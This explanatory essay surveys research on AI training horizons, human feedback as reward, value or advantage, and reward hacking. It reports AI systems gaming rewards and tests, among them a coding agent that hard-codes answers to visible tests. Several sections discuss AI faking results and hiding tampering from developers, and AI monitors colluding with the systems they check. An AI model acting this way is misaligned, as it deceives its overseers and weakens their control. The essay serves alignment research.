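A ban would be easier to accept if people had little need for long-horizon planners. In 2022 the Harvard computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AI has its greatest advantage over people in short, well-defined decisions. They thought intelligence matters less for long-term planning, and cited as evidence that chief executives don't have the very highest IQs. On this view, people could set the long-term goals and use short-horizon systems both to do most of the work and to check and contain any AI that pursued its own long-term goals.

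Christiano agreed that deliberately focusing on narrow, short-term systems could significantly delay the most serious alignment problems, though not indefinitely. He found the evidence about chief executives weak, because they are usually quite intelligent, experience also matters, and companies don't select them perfectly.

He was more worried about relying on AI systems to contain other AI systems. If these helpers are much better than people at short tasks, people will depend on them to notice and prevent bad behaviour. If alignment problems are widespread, the helpers may have them too and join the systems they are supposed to restrain. Barak and Edelman's defence therefore depends on the helpers having different faults from the systems they check, or at least on people being able to find the faults they share.

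Christiano also doubted that developers would keep their feedback short-term. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software. The company could review the code and the AI's explanation, or run the code and see how users react in the first hour. Running the code is more informative, but it also rewards software that hides faults or fakes user reports. Weeks later, the company discovers some of this tampering and trains the AI not to repeat it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people would discover within weeks. In the second case, each sensible correction of this kind gives the AI a reason to consider consequences further ahead, even though the company only wanted good code.

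His wild guess was that there was about a 40% chance of a significant problem with tampering if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. Edelman replied that companies would have good reason to prevent it, since an AI that fakes its results harms its owner much as a dishonest employee would. Christiano thought this incentive could make matters worse. Companies would quickly train away any tampering common enough to reduce their profits, without necessarily finding out whether the AI had stopped or had only become harder to catch.

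### Longer tasks and existing laws

Developers have meanwhile built agents that can complete much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take to do it, as one of its researchers explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest time horizon of any public model was about one hour. In January 2026, the researcher made forecasts for the year, and a month later thought the ones for software engineering had been much too conservative.

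Estimates for long tasks have been uncertain because timing people on them is slow and expensive. The task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

METR's time horizons measure task length, not optimisation horizon, so they can't show how close developers have come to building the agents that Cohen and colleagues would ban. They do show that developers are already building agents for long tasks, and a ban that covered training could force those developers to change their methods.

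No major law in force in late 2026 appears to limit training horizons. Osogami's *Position* (2025) notes that regulations often use the amount of computation as a proxy for danger. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A developer can comply with both while training an agent on outcomes thousands of steps away.

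Osogami would instead regulate agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. That would limit how long an agent works without human involvement, but an agent trained over a long horizon could still comply by stopping often enough for approval.

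## Do human judgements measure immediate reward or long-run value?

The right training horizon for an agent that learns from people depends partly on what their judgements measure. Suppose a robot is walking towards a door and its trainer presses a button marked "good". The trainer may mean that the step was valuable in itself, or only that it brought the robot closer to the door. If the trainer is rewarding progress, a robot that maximises its total reward over a long run can earn the same reward repeatedly by stepping back and approaching again.

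### Reward, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has separate names for the things a trainer might be judging:

- The *reward*, r(s, a), is what action a is worth in state s, leaving aside everything that follows.
- The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible.
- The *action value*, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′), adds the value of the next state, s′, to the reward for the action.
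- The *advantage*, Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. The best action has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages.

Suppose the robot earns 10 for reaching the door and loses 1 for every step, with γ = 1. The value of its position is then 9 when it is one step from the door, 8 at two steps and 7 at three.

| Distance from the door | Action | Reward | Action value | Advantage |
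|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | Forward | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| Two steps | Back | −1 | 6 | −2 |
| One step | Forward, reaching the door | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| One step | Back | −1 | 7 | −2 |

Two steps from the door, the immediate reward is the same in both directions, so a myopic robot can't use it to decide which way to go. The action values and the advantages both favour walking forward. If the trainer's judgements measure either of these, a robot that takes the best-judged action at each step goes straight to the door. Training at γ = 0 is then correct, because the judgements already take the future into account.

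If the robot instead maximises the sum of the action values and has unlimited time, it never reaches the door. Walking from two steps away to one step away and back scores 8 + 7 = 15, and the robot can repeat this lap indefinitely. Walking to the door scores 8 + 9 = 17, but only once, so two laps score more. This happens because every action value includes the 10 for reaching the door, and the robot counts that 10 again at each step. Moderate discounting doesn't prevent this. If the judgements stay the same, the robot still turns back at the last step whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.2.

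Advantages are safer to add up. The lap's total advantage is −2, the same as its true reward. The two match because at γ = 1 each advantage equals r + V(s′) − V(s), and the values cancel when the robot returns to where it started. Exact advantages therefore never make a loop look better than it is.

### People who train agents by reward and punishment

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone asked how heavily an agent should discount the rewards a person gives it. They noticed that earlier researchers had all discounted steeply, a pattern nobody had pointed out. Most had used γ between 0.7 and 0.9. One group had used 0.99, but its agent took a step every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13% of its weight.

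Knox and Stone suspected that frequent praise causes problems when an agent gives much weight to future reward. In data from their earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more reward than punishment, including eight whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game of Tetris. With this much praise, an agent can probably find a sequence of actions that returns it to its starting point with a positive total reward. Knox and Stone called this the "positive circuits" problem. At a discount factor of γ = 1, the agent can repeat the circuit for unlimited total reward, more than any reward for finishing the task. At γ = 0.99, a circuit that averages 0.5 per step is still worth about 50.

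Knox and Stone first tested this on the mountain car task, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. Nineteen people had already trained agents on the task by pressing one key for +1 and another for −1. Knox and Stone fitted a model to each person's feedback, then used the 19 models as reward functions for new agents with different discount factors (γ). All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99, meaning the car never reached the top before time ran out. These agents collected more predicted human reward than the agents that did the task well, so they had not failed to learn. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and all five were going round in circuits.

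The 19 trainers had been teaching agents that maximised only immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. So in a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each taught a simulated robot to cross a small maze, and the robot used the same γ during the lesson as when choosing actions. Success fell steadily as γ rose from 0 to 1. Significantly more people taught the robot to reach the goal all five times at γ = 0 than at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), though the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Some trainers tried to adapt, and one whose robot had a γ of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 sets of feedback contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from people who had punished more than they praised.

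These results are strong evidence against treating a trainer's praise as an ordinary reward in tasks that end at a goal. They are weaker evidence about what the praise means, because a trainer who praises progress and one who is simply generous can both create positive circuits.

A short horizon also has a drawback in these tasks. At γ = 0, the trainer has to teach the robot what to do in every situation, whereas a far-sighted robot could work out a route from the location of the goal. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found a way to gain some of the benefit of a longer horizon. They sent the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that reaching the goal no longer ended its rewards. Performance was then generally high at every γ below 1. Robots with high discount factors also learned more about where the goal was, which should help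 them when a familiar route is blocked.

The improvement depended on the learning algorithm. It was clear when the robot kept its estimates up to date for the whole maze. Performance dropped when the robot updated its estimates for nearby positions more often than for distant ones, as many common algorithms do. Knox and Stone attribute the drop to the same excess of praise.

### The same step, praised or punished

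If feedback measured the reward for a step, people would give the same step the same score regardless of how the agent had behaved before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each move, they set a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

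The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and had programmed it to behave accordingly in the first two rounds. A bad dog walked through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round every dog took the detour. This was the average score for its first step:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average score | Median score |
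|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it was not. Neither the immediate reward nor the advantage as defined above can explain the change of sign, since both are the same for all three dogs. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people judge an action against the learner's current behaviour:

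Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q and V now assume that the learner goes on behaving as it does at present.

Suppose three actions have action values of 1, 2 and 3. Trying the middle one earns +1 for a learner that has always chosen the worst, and −1 for a learner that has always chosen the best. The proposal doesn't fit the data perfectly. A dog that had always taken the detour should have scored about 0 for taking it again, but people punished it. They may also have been comparing the detour with the route they wanted.

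Feedback of this kind suits a learner that does not sum feedback over time. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, an algorithm that makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the feedback on it. If the feedback equals the action's advantage over current behaviour, the changes on average move the policy in the direction that increases its long-run return. The algorithm does not have to predict later feedback, because the trainer has already considered the action's later effects. The researchers used COACH to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds.

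Setting γ to 0 is not enough, however, if the learner stores old feedback as permanent scores. People may praise a mediocre action early in training because it is an improvement, and later stop praising a good action because the learner has mastered it. MacGlashan and colleagues found that TAMER, an earlier myopic method Knox and Stone used to model trainers' feedback, could unlearn a behaviour when the praise for it tapered off. Even with a one-step horizon, a developer could run into a similar problem by training a reward model on judgements of an early policy and continuing to use that model as the policy improves.

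### Preferences that reveal advantage

Comparisons raise the same question as praise. The standard method, which Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games and simulated robots, assumes that people choose the clip with the higher total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this seems wrong. In each of two clips, an agent takes two steps across a grid and receives a reward of −1 per step. One agent follows the best route, while the other strays far enough to lower the total reward for its whole journey by 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard method predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. If people compare total advantages instead, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that they will choose the better route about 98% of the time. An earlier study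 by Knox and other researchers found that advantages explained people's actual choices better than total reward did.

A developer who applies the standard method to such choices learns an estimate of the advantages but mistakes it for a reward function. Knox and colleagues show that this mistake is harmless if the estimate is exact. No action scores above 0 and the best action in every state scores exactly 0, so the highest possible total from any state is also 0. The agent reaches this total by taking the best action each time, whatever the value of γ. Learning is also faster, because the best action always has the highest immediate score.

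Real estimates contain errors, and comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the zero point. Adding 2 to every advantage in the robot example raises the total for a lap from −2 to +2, so a robot that maximises the total score walks back and forth forever. If the estimates are too low instead, every loop has a negative total and the agent tries to end the task as soon as it can, which is just as bad if the task is to keep something going.

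Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 90 small grid worlds, using computer-generated preferences based on advantages. Over 1,080 runs, they compared an agent that maximised the sum of the learned scores with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total score correctly predicted which agent would do better. Mistaking advantage for reward was therefore usually harmless in these worlds, and loops explained nearly all the exceptions.

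As a partial remedy, they also suggest letting some of the compared clips run past the end of the task, where every step has a reward of 0. This gives the learned scores a fixed reference point. It moved the best score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

### Means that look like ends

People may also judge a clip by how promising its final situation looks, which is closer to value than to advantage. This is more dangerous for a far-sighted agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, say that a learned reward *conflates* reward and value if, apart from a change of scale or zero point, it equals

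(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where β is a number above 0 and at most 1. They call β the degree of conflation. Their main example has three states:

- The *common state* has a reward of 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε at each step and moves to the halfway state.
- The *halfway state*, which they call the instrumental goal, has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move on to the final goal.
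- The *final goal* has a large reward, M. The agent always returns to the common state at the next step.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step halfway and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that stays halfway earns −1 per step, which is the worst.

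Suppose that the learned reward is correct except that it assigns 1 to the halfway state, because people like to see the agent making progress. Under this learned reward, completing the cycle earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying halfway earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the learned average therefore stays halfway, and its true average is −1 per step. The table also shows what happens if the agent receives the values themselves, measured from the common state.

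| Scores for the common state, halfway state and goal | Average score for completing the cycle | Average score for staying halfway | What a far-sighted agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward: 0, −1, 20 | 0.19 | −1 | Completes the cycle |
| Slightly wrong reward: 0, 1, 20 | 0.21 | 1 | Stays halfway |
| Value: 0, 18.6, 19.8 | 0.38 | 18.6 | Stays halfway |

The slightly wrong reward in the second row has a degree of conflation of about 0.10, and a little over 0.06 would be enough to make the agent stay halfway. This threshold is roughly 1/M + ε when M is large and ε is small, so it falls to about 0.002 with M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the degree of conflation, the agent stays halfway if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

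An agent with a shorter horizon can use the same scores safely. If it looks only at the score of the next state, it leaves the halfway state under all three sets of scores, because the goal always scores higher. With the slightly wrong reward, a discounting agent still leaves at γ = 0.95 but stays at γ = 0.97. Its behaviour switches at about 0.96, where the discounted total of many small rewards begins to exceed the single large one.

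Knox and Stone's remedy of letting the task continue after the goal doesn't help here, because this task already continues. The problem is the long wait before the agent can reach the goal again. Marklund and colleagues think a situation is vulnerable when the agent can't often return to high-reward states and can easily remain in a state with high value but low reward.

Their second theorem shows how ordinary preference learning could produce such scores. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting state, and judge each by the reward so far plus the value of the state where it ends. The reward in the starting state is the same for both steps and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the value of the next state. With unlimited data, the standard method then learns the value function and uses it as the reward. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this leads to the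 worst outcome whenever M is above about 1.01, so the goal doesn't have to be especially valuable. Comparing longer clips produces a mixture of reward and value.

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and others, who trained agents on a reward function learned from people. The learned reward rose as the agent went up the ladder, and one trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Van Roy explains in his lecture notes that the top of the ladder is valuable only as a step towards the key, but the agent received reward for being there. The agent could stay on the ladder indefinitely, whereas completing the level would have ended its rewards.

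Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer and longer periods. A reward model trained on comparisons of therapists' transcripts might give each short success a high score. The AI would then receive more reward by repeating one-minute exercises forever than by curing the patient, who would no longer need therapy. A provider would presumably notice and correct this fault, but the agent might then pursue another intermediate goal.

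The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues accept that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They show that a small error of this kind can be enough to produce the worst possible behaviour, but they don't estimate how often this happens in practice.

### Separating goals from beliefs

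If people's choices mix reward with value, a learning method could try to separate the two. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose to score each compared clip by

the sum of the rewards in the clip + V(final state),

where V is the person's own estimate of what will follow. The method learns both the rewards and V from people's choices, and the agent then maximises only the rewards. In the Montezuma case, it could attribute people's liking for the top of the ladder to V and leave the reward for being there at zero.

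V doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure on its right, but wrongly believes that walking off the left edge of the grid will bring it out on the right. The person therefore prefers clips in which the robot heads left. A method that treats these preferences as correct advantages can infer that there is something good on the left. Marklund and Van Roy's method attributes them to a mistaken V, so it can still learn that the person wants the treasure.

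They tested this on a 5×5 grid with two simulated people who wanted the robot to reach the same corner. One believed the robot could pass through walls. The people made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the average error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning was slower when the simulated people gave more weight to the future, and faster when both clips ended in the same place, because V then cancels out. The simulated people also followed the formula the method assumes. Real people might judge clips differently, such as by improvement over past behaviour, as the dog trainers did.

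### The same judgements under different kinds of training

People seem to include the future in their judgements, which strengthens the case for approval because a myopic learner needs feedback that does this. But the learner also acquires the overseer's false beliefs. If the overseer wrongly thinks the robot can leave on the left and return on the right, the overseer approves of walking left, and the robot does so. A far-sighted agent that had learned only the goal could discover that the left side is a dead end. This supports Ngo's view that approval limits what an agent can learn, while the positive circuits support Shah's view that people find actions easier to judge than rewards.

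Even in one step, a developer can count the same benefit twice. MONA's approval should cover only later benefits. In the earlier program-repair example, the correct totals are 1.0 for the quick patch and 1.3 for reading the code. If the overseer's scores already cover each action as a whole and the developer adds the immediate rewards again, 0.6 for the patch and 0.3 for reading, both totals become 1.6 and the agent no longer has a reason to prefer reading the code.

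Supporters of ordinary RL can avoid much of the ambiguity by asking people to judge finished work. Knox and colleagues point out that when two clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events, total reward and total advantage predict the same choice. The evaluator then has nothing left to predict within the task. Whole-conversation comparisons come close to this, although a conversation can still affect the user after it ends. Hindsight feedback helps in a similar way because the evaluator can see part of what happened instead of predicting it.

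Step-by-step supervision is more prone to rewarding extra steps. If a judge gives every useful-looking step a positive score and training maximises the sum, an agent can score higher by taking more such steps. Lightman and colleagues' scoring method avoids this by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. An extra step can then only lower the score or leave it unchanged, much as an extra action can't raise a total advantage above 0.

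Chatbots trained on single replies have largely avoided the problem of loops. Knox and colleagues note that ignoring the rest of the conversation is hard to justify if the scores that ChatGPT's developers learned from comparisons are rewards, but correct if they are advantages. In the second case, the developers used the right method but misdescribed it. Knox and colleagues did not test this reinterpretation on a language model. It may also require more foresight than raters have, since a rating can include only the later effects that the rater expects.

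The danger would arise if a developer trained a model to maximise the sum of scores learned from single replies over a long conversation. A model that earned a high score for each clarifying question, for example, could go on asking and never answer, like the agent on the ladder. But the chatbots in the experiments with evolving penalties learned to ask too many questions even from single replies, without a long horizon. The studies of loops used mazes, a simulated car and an Atari game, and their discount thresholds don't apply to conversations, where one step can be a whole reply.

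## Does a longer horizon make errors in the reward worse?

A developer can increase the optimisation pressure on a flawed reward either by optimising more strongly at the same horizon (for example, training a chatbot for longer on the scores of single replies) or by lengthening the horizon. The case for myopic training needs evidence about the effect of the horizon itself, but many experiments vary only the strength of optimisation, the agent's ability or the length of the task.

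### Optimising harder on single replies

Strong optimisation can make the result worse even when the horizon is one reply. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a smaller model's scores and used the gold model to check whether the replies had improved.

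One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. It also moves the system further from its original behaviour, by a KL divergence of

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R followed these formulas:

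- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α reflects how fast the replies improve at first, and β reflects how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. If α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 replies:

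| Replies to choose from | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The smaller reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

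Random noise in the reward would not cause such a decline. If noise and true quality are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any rise in the score comes from real improvement in the replies. Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because optimisation produced replies unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A penalty on KL divergence only had the same effect as stopping training early.

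One of their examples shows that the gold model was itself imperfect. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 replies was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 described a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between the gold model's choices and what people want.

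*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar declines in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, and correcting for reply length did not prevent the decline.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, produced a much sharper collapse. They trained a small language model to answer mathematical problems, but left a loophole that let it earn the reward without solving them. The flawed reward reached about 0.9 within about 50 training steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the training problems and to 0 after two. They largely prevented this by training the model briefly on clean examples, then restricting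 later training to similar changes in the network. With that restriction, the true reward was still above 0.5 after two passes.

In all these experiments, each episode ended after the model gave one answer, so the optimisation horizon and the task length stayed the same. The results show that one-step training does not rule out reward hacking. A developer who keeps the horizon short still has to limit how strongly the training optimises a flawed reward.

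### Accurate reward models that lead to bad results

Testing a reward model before using it may not reveal a dangerous error. Suppose a chatbot can give 1,000 different replies. The reward model correctly scores 999 of them, which are worth between 0 and 1. The last reply is worth −10, but the reward model scores it 2. In a test on random pairs, only 0.2% of the pairs would include the bad reply, so the reward model would be at least 99.8% accurate. The highest-scoring of 10 random replies would be the bad one about 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 63% of the time. A policy that fully maximised the score would always give the bad reply.

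*Regret* is the shortfall from the best achievable result. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts regret. They made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as flawed versions of it, and optimised a language model against each.

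More accurate reward models generally led to better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and the final result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Wen and colleagues think PPO is harder to predict because it optimises more aggressively. PPO moves the policy towards replies with high scores, so mistakes about the best replies matter more than mistakes about ordinary ones.

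Another reason not to choose a reward model on accuracy alone is that accuracy measures only whether the better reply scores higher, not by how much. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports an experiment in which a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little trained a worse policy than less accurate models did. When scores are nearly equal, the training algorithm changes the policy only slightly, so the policy learns slowly, which is a different problem from reward hacking.

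Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that such failures arise because any reward simplifies the intended goal. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score, and strong optimisation favours whichever is easier to produce.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate how much a developer can rely on a reward that is accurate for familiar behaviour. Suppose the flawed reward has a correlation of r with the true reward when the agent follows a trusted policy. If a new policy raises the flawed reward by G, then it changes the true reward by at least

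rG − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²),

with both rewards measured in standard deviations. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies distribute their time among states and actions. With r = 0.9 and G = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.46 if D = 2. If D = 10, the formula guarantees only that it falls by no more than 0.41. If the new policy reaches situations that the trusted policy never visits, there is no guarantee at all, because the reward could be arbitrarily wrong there.

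Long tasks give an agent more chances to reach unfamiliar situations by accident, even if it was trained myopically. An agent with a 1% chance of entering one at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps.

### Sudden changes as agents become abler

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit the same flawed reward more. They built nine flawed rewards for simulated traffic, a simulated epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game, then trained agents with neural networks of very different sizes. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases the decline was abrupt.

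In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true aim was to shorten people's journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain network size, the agent stopped the car on the slip road and never merged. The many cars already on the motorway could then go faster, which raised the average speed. But the average journey became much longer because the stopped car never arrived.

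A developer who tested only smaller agents would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies automatically by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's. Every method they tried scored below 60% on at least one task. Random guessing would score 50%.

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' ability, but not the optimisation horizon or the task length. The traffic and epidemic tasks lasted hundreds of steps, and they didn't train one-step agents for comparison. Their results give us reason to doubt that a reward that works for today's agents will work for more capable ones, but they don't show whether a shorter horizon would have helped.

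### Planning less far ahead with an inaccurate model

Older research on planning does vary the horizon. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that use limited data to estimate where each action leads, then plan with that estimate. The researchers judged the plans at a high discount factor, usually 0.99, but agents often did better when they planned with a lower one and so looked less far ahead.

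Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 2 now, or walk five steps to a door with a reward of 10 behind it. The door opens only 10% of the time, but it opened both times in the robot's data, so the robot assumes it always will. At γ = 0.99, the robot values the walk at 10 × 0.99⁵, or about 9.5, though its true value is about 0.95. At γ = 0.7, the robot values the walk at about 1.7 and takes the 2. It still overestimates the door's chance of opening by just as much, but the error has less influence on its decision.

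Jiang and colleagues explain this as a form of overfitting, in which an agent treats accidents in its data as real patterns. Which policy looks optimal depends on where the agent thinks its actions lead, and a longer horizon increases the number of policies that could look optimal. An environment with ten states and two actions has 1,024 possible policies. If no rewards are tied, exactly one of them can be optimal at γ = 0. If some states offer less reward than others, at least 256 can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. With more candidates, the agent is more likely to choose one that looks good by accident.

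They also prove a limit on the loss. With high probability, it is at most

(γ* − γ) R / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + 2R √(L/2n) / (1 − γ)²,

where γ* is the discount factor for judging the plans, γ the one for making them, R the highest possible reward and n the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. L grows with the logarithm of the number of policies that could be optimal. The first part is the cost of ignoring the future, and it disappears when γ = γ*. The second part is the cost of the inaccurate estimate. Its factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 1 at γ = 0, 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99, but the whole term shrinks as n grows.

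In one set of simulations, the best planning horizon was neither the shortest nor the longest, and it grew as the agent collected more data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) draws on this result to treat a lower discount factor as one way to prevent overfitting.

An agent's accuracy in predicting one step ahead may not show how far ahead it can safely plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a system that predicts the effects of its actions. Versions with more accurate one-step predictions planned better over a short horizon, but over a longer one, the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions. The versions also differed in how much of the past they could use, so prediction accuracy may not have caused these results.

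This research is only an analogy for a wrong reward, because the agents in it were wrong about where their actions led. The proof behind the formula assumes the agents know the true reward. In another proof by Jiang and colleagues, the agents estimate the reward from samples, but those errors are random and average out. With enough data, the robot would discover that the door rarely opens and could safely plan further ahead. But if a designer had mistakenly put a reward of 10 behind the door, more data would only make the robot more likely to collect it.

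The argument about counting policies doesn't apply to errors in the reward either. Jiang and colleagues note that if the reward could be anything, any policy could be optimal at any discount factor, including γ = 0. A short horizon therefore can't protect an agent from a reward that is wrong about the present step.

### Errors that an agent can seek out

Whether a longer horizon makes a wrong reward more harmful depends partly on where the errors are. If every recorded reward is within 0.1 of the true one, the recorded return is wrong by at most 0.1 at γ = 0 and at most 10 at γ = 0.99. The largest possible true return also grows by a factor of 100, so the maximum error is no larger relative to the largest possible return.

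A longer horizon does more damage when large errors in the reward are concentrated in a few situations that the agent can bring about, because the agent may accept several steps of low reward to reach one. In the camera experiment with MONA, for example, the agent began to hack the reward once its horizon was long enough. The task and the reward stayed the same, so the experiment directly tested the effect of the optimisation horizon, although in a very small grid.

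Similarly, in the theory of reward conflation, a far-sighted agent can settle at a halfway point that a short-sighted one would leave. The theorems about power-seeking support the same conclusion.

A longer horizon can also reduce the harm from errors in the reward. The recommender system that chose clickbait with a one-step horizon avoided it with a longer one, because later rewards accounted for what the immediate reward missed.

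### Larger programs and thinner tests

Coding agents provide more recent evidence about long tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming projects, from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the written instructions required. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

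Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests. On projects where the researchers' own solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between visible and hidden test pass rates was 21 percentage points. On projects above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning an agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

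The number of visible tests per thousand lines of code also fell, from about ten in the short projects to just over one in the long ones. The short projects averaged 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines, and the long ones averaged 54 for about 45,600 lines. Much of the larger gap may be due to how little of each program the visible tests covered.

Few of the gaps came from deliberate cheating. In the clearest case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agent produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the table scored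 higher on the visible tests.

More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its developer would reject it, but the agent may simply have failed to build something better. Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the gap between visible and hidden pass rates from 35 points to 9 on the database project, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler.

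More capable models had smaller gaps, which seems to conflict with what Pan and colleagues found, probably because the training differed. Pan and colleagues trained each agent on the flawed reward, so greater capability helped it exploit that reward. Zhao and colleagues used existing models without training them further. Both weak and strong models could pass the visible tests, but the strong ones more often did so by building a program that worked. The result doesn't show that capability would still help after long training on the visible tests.

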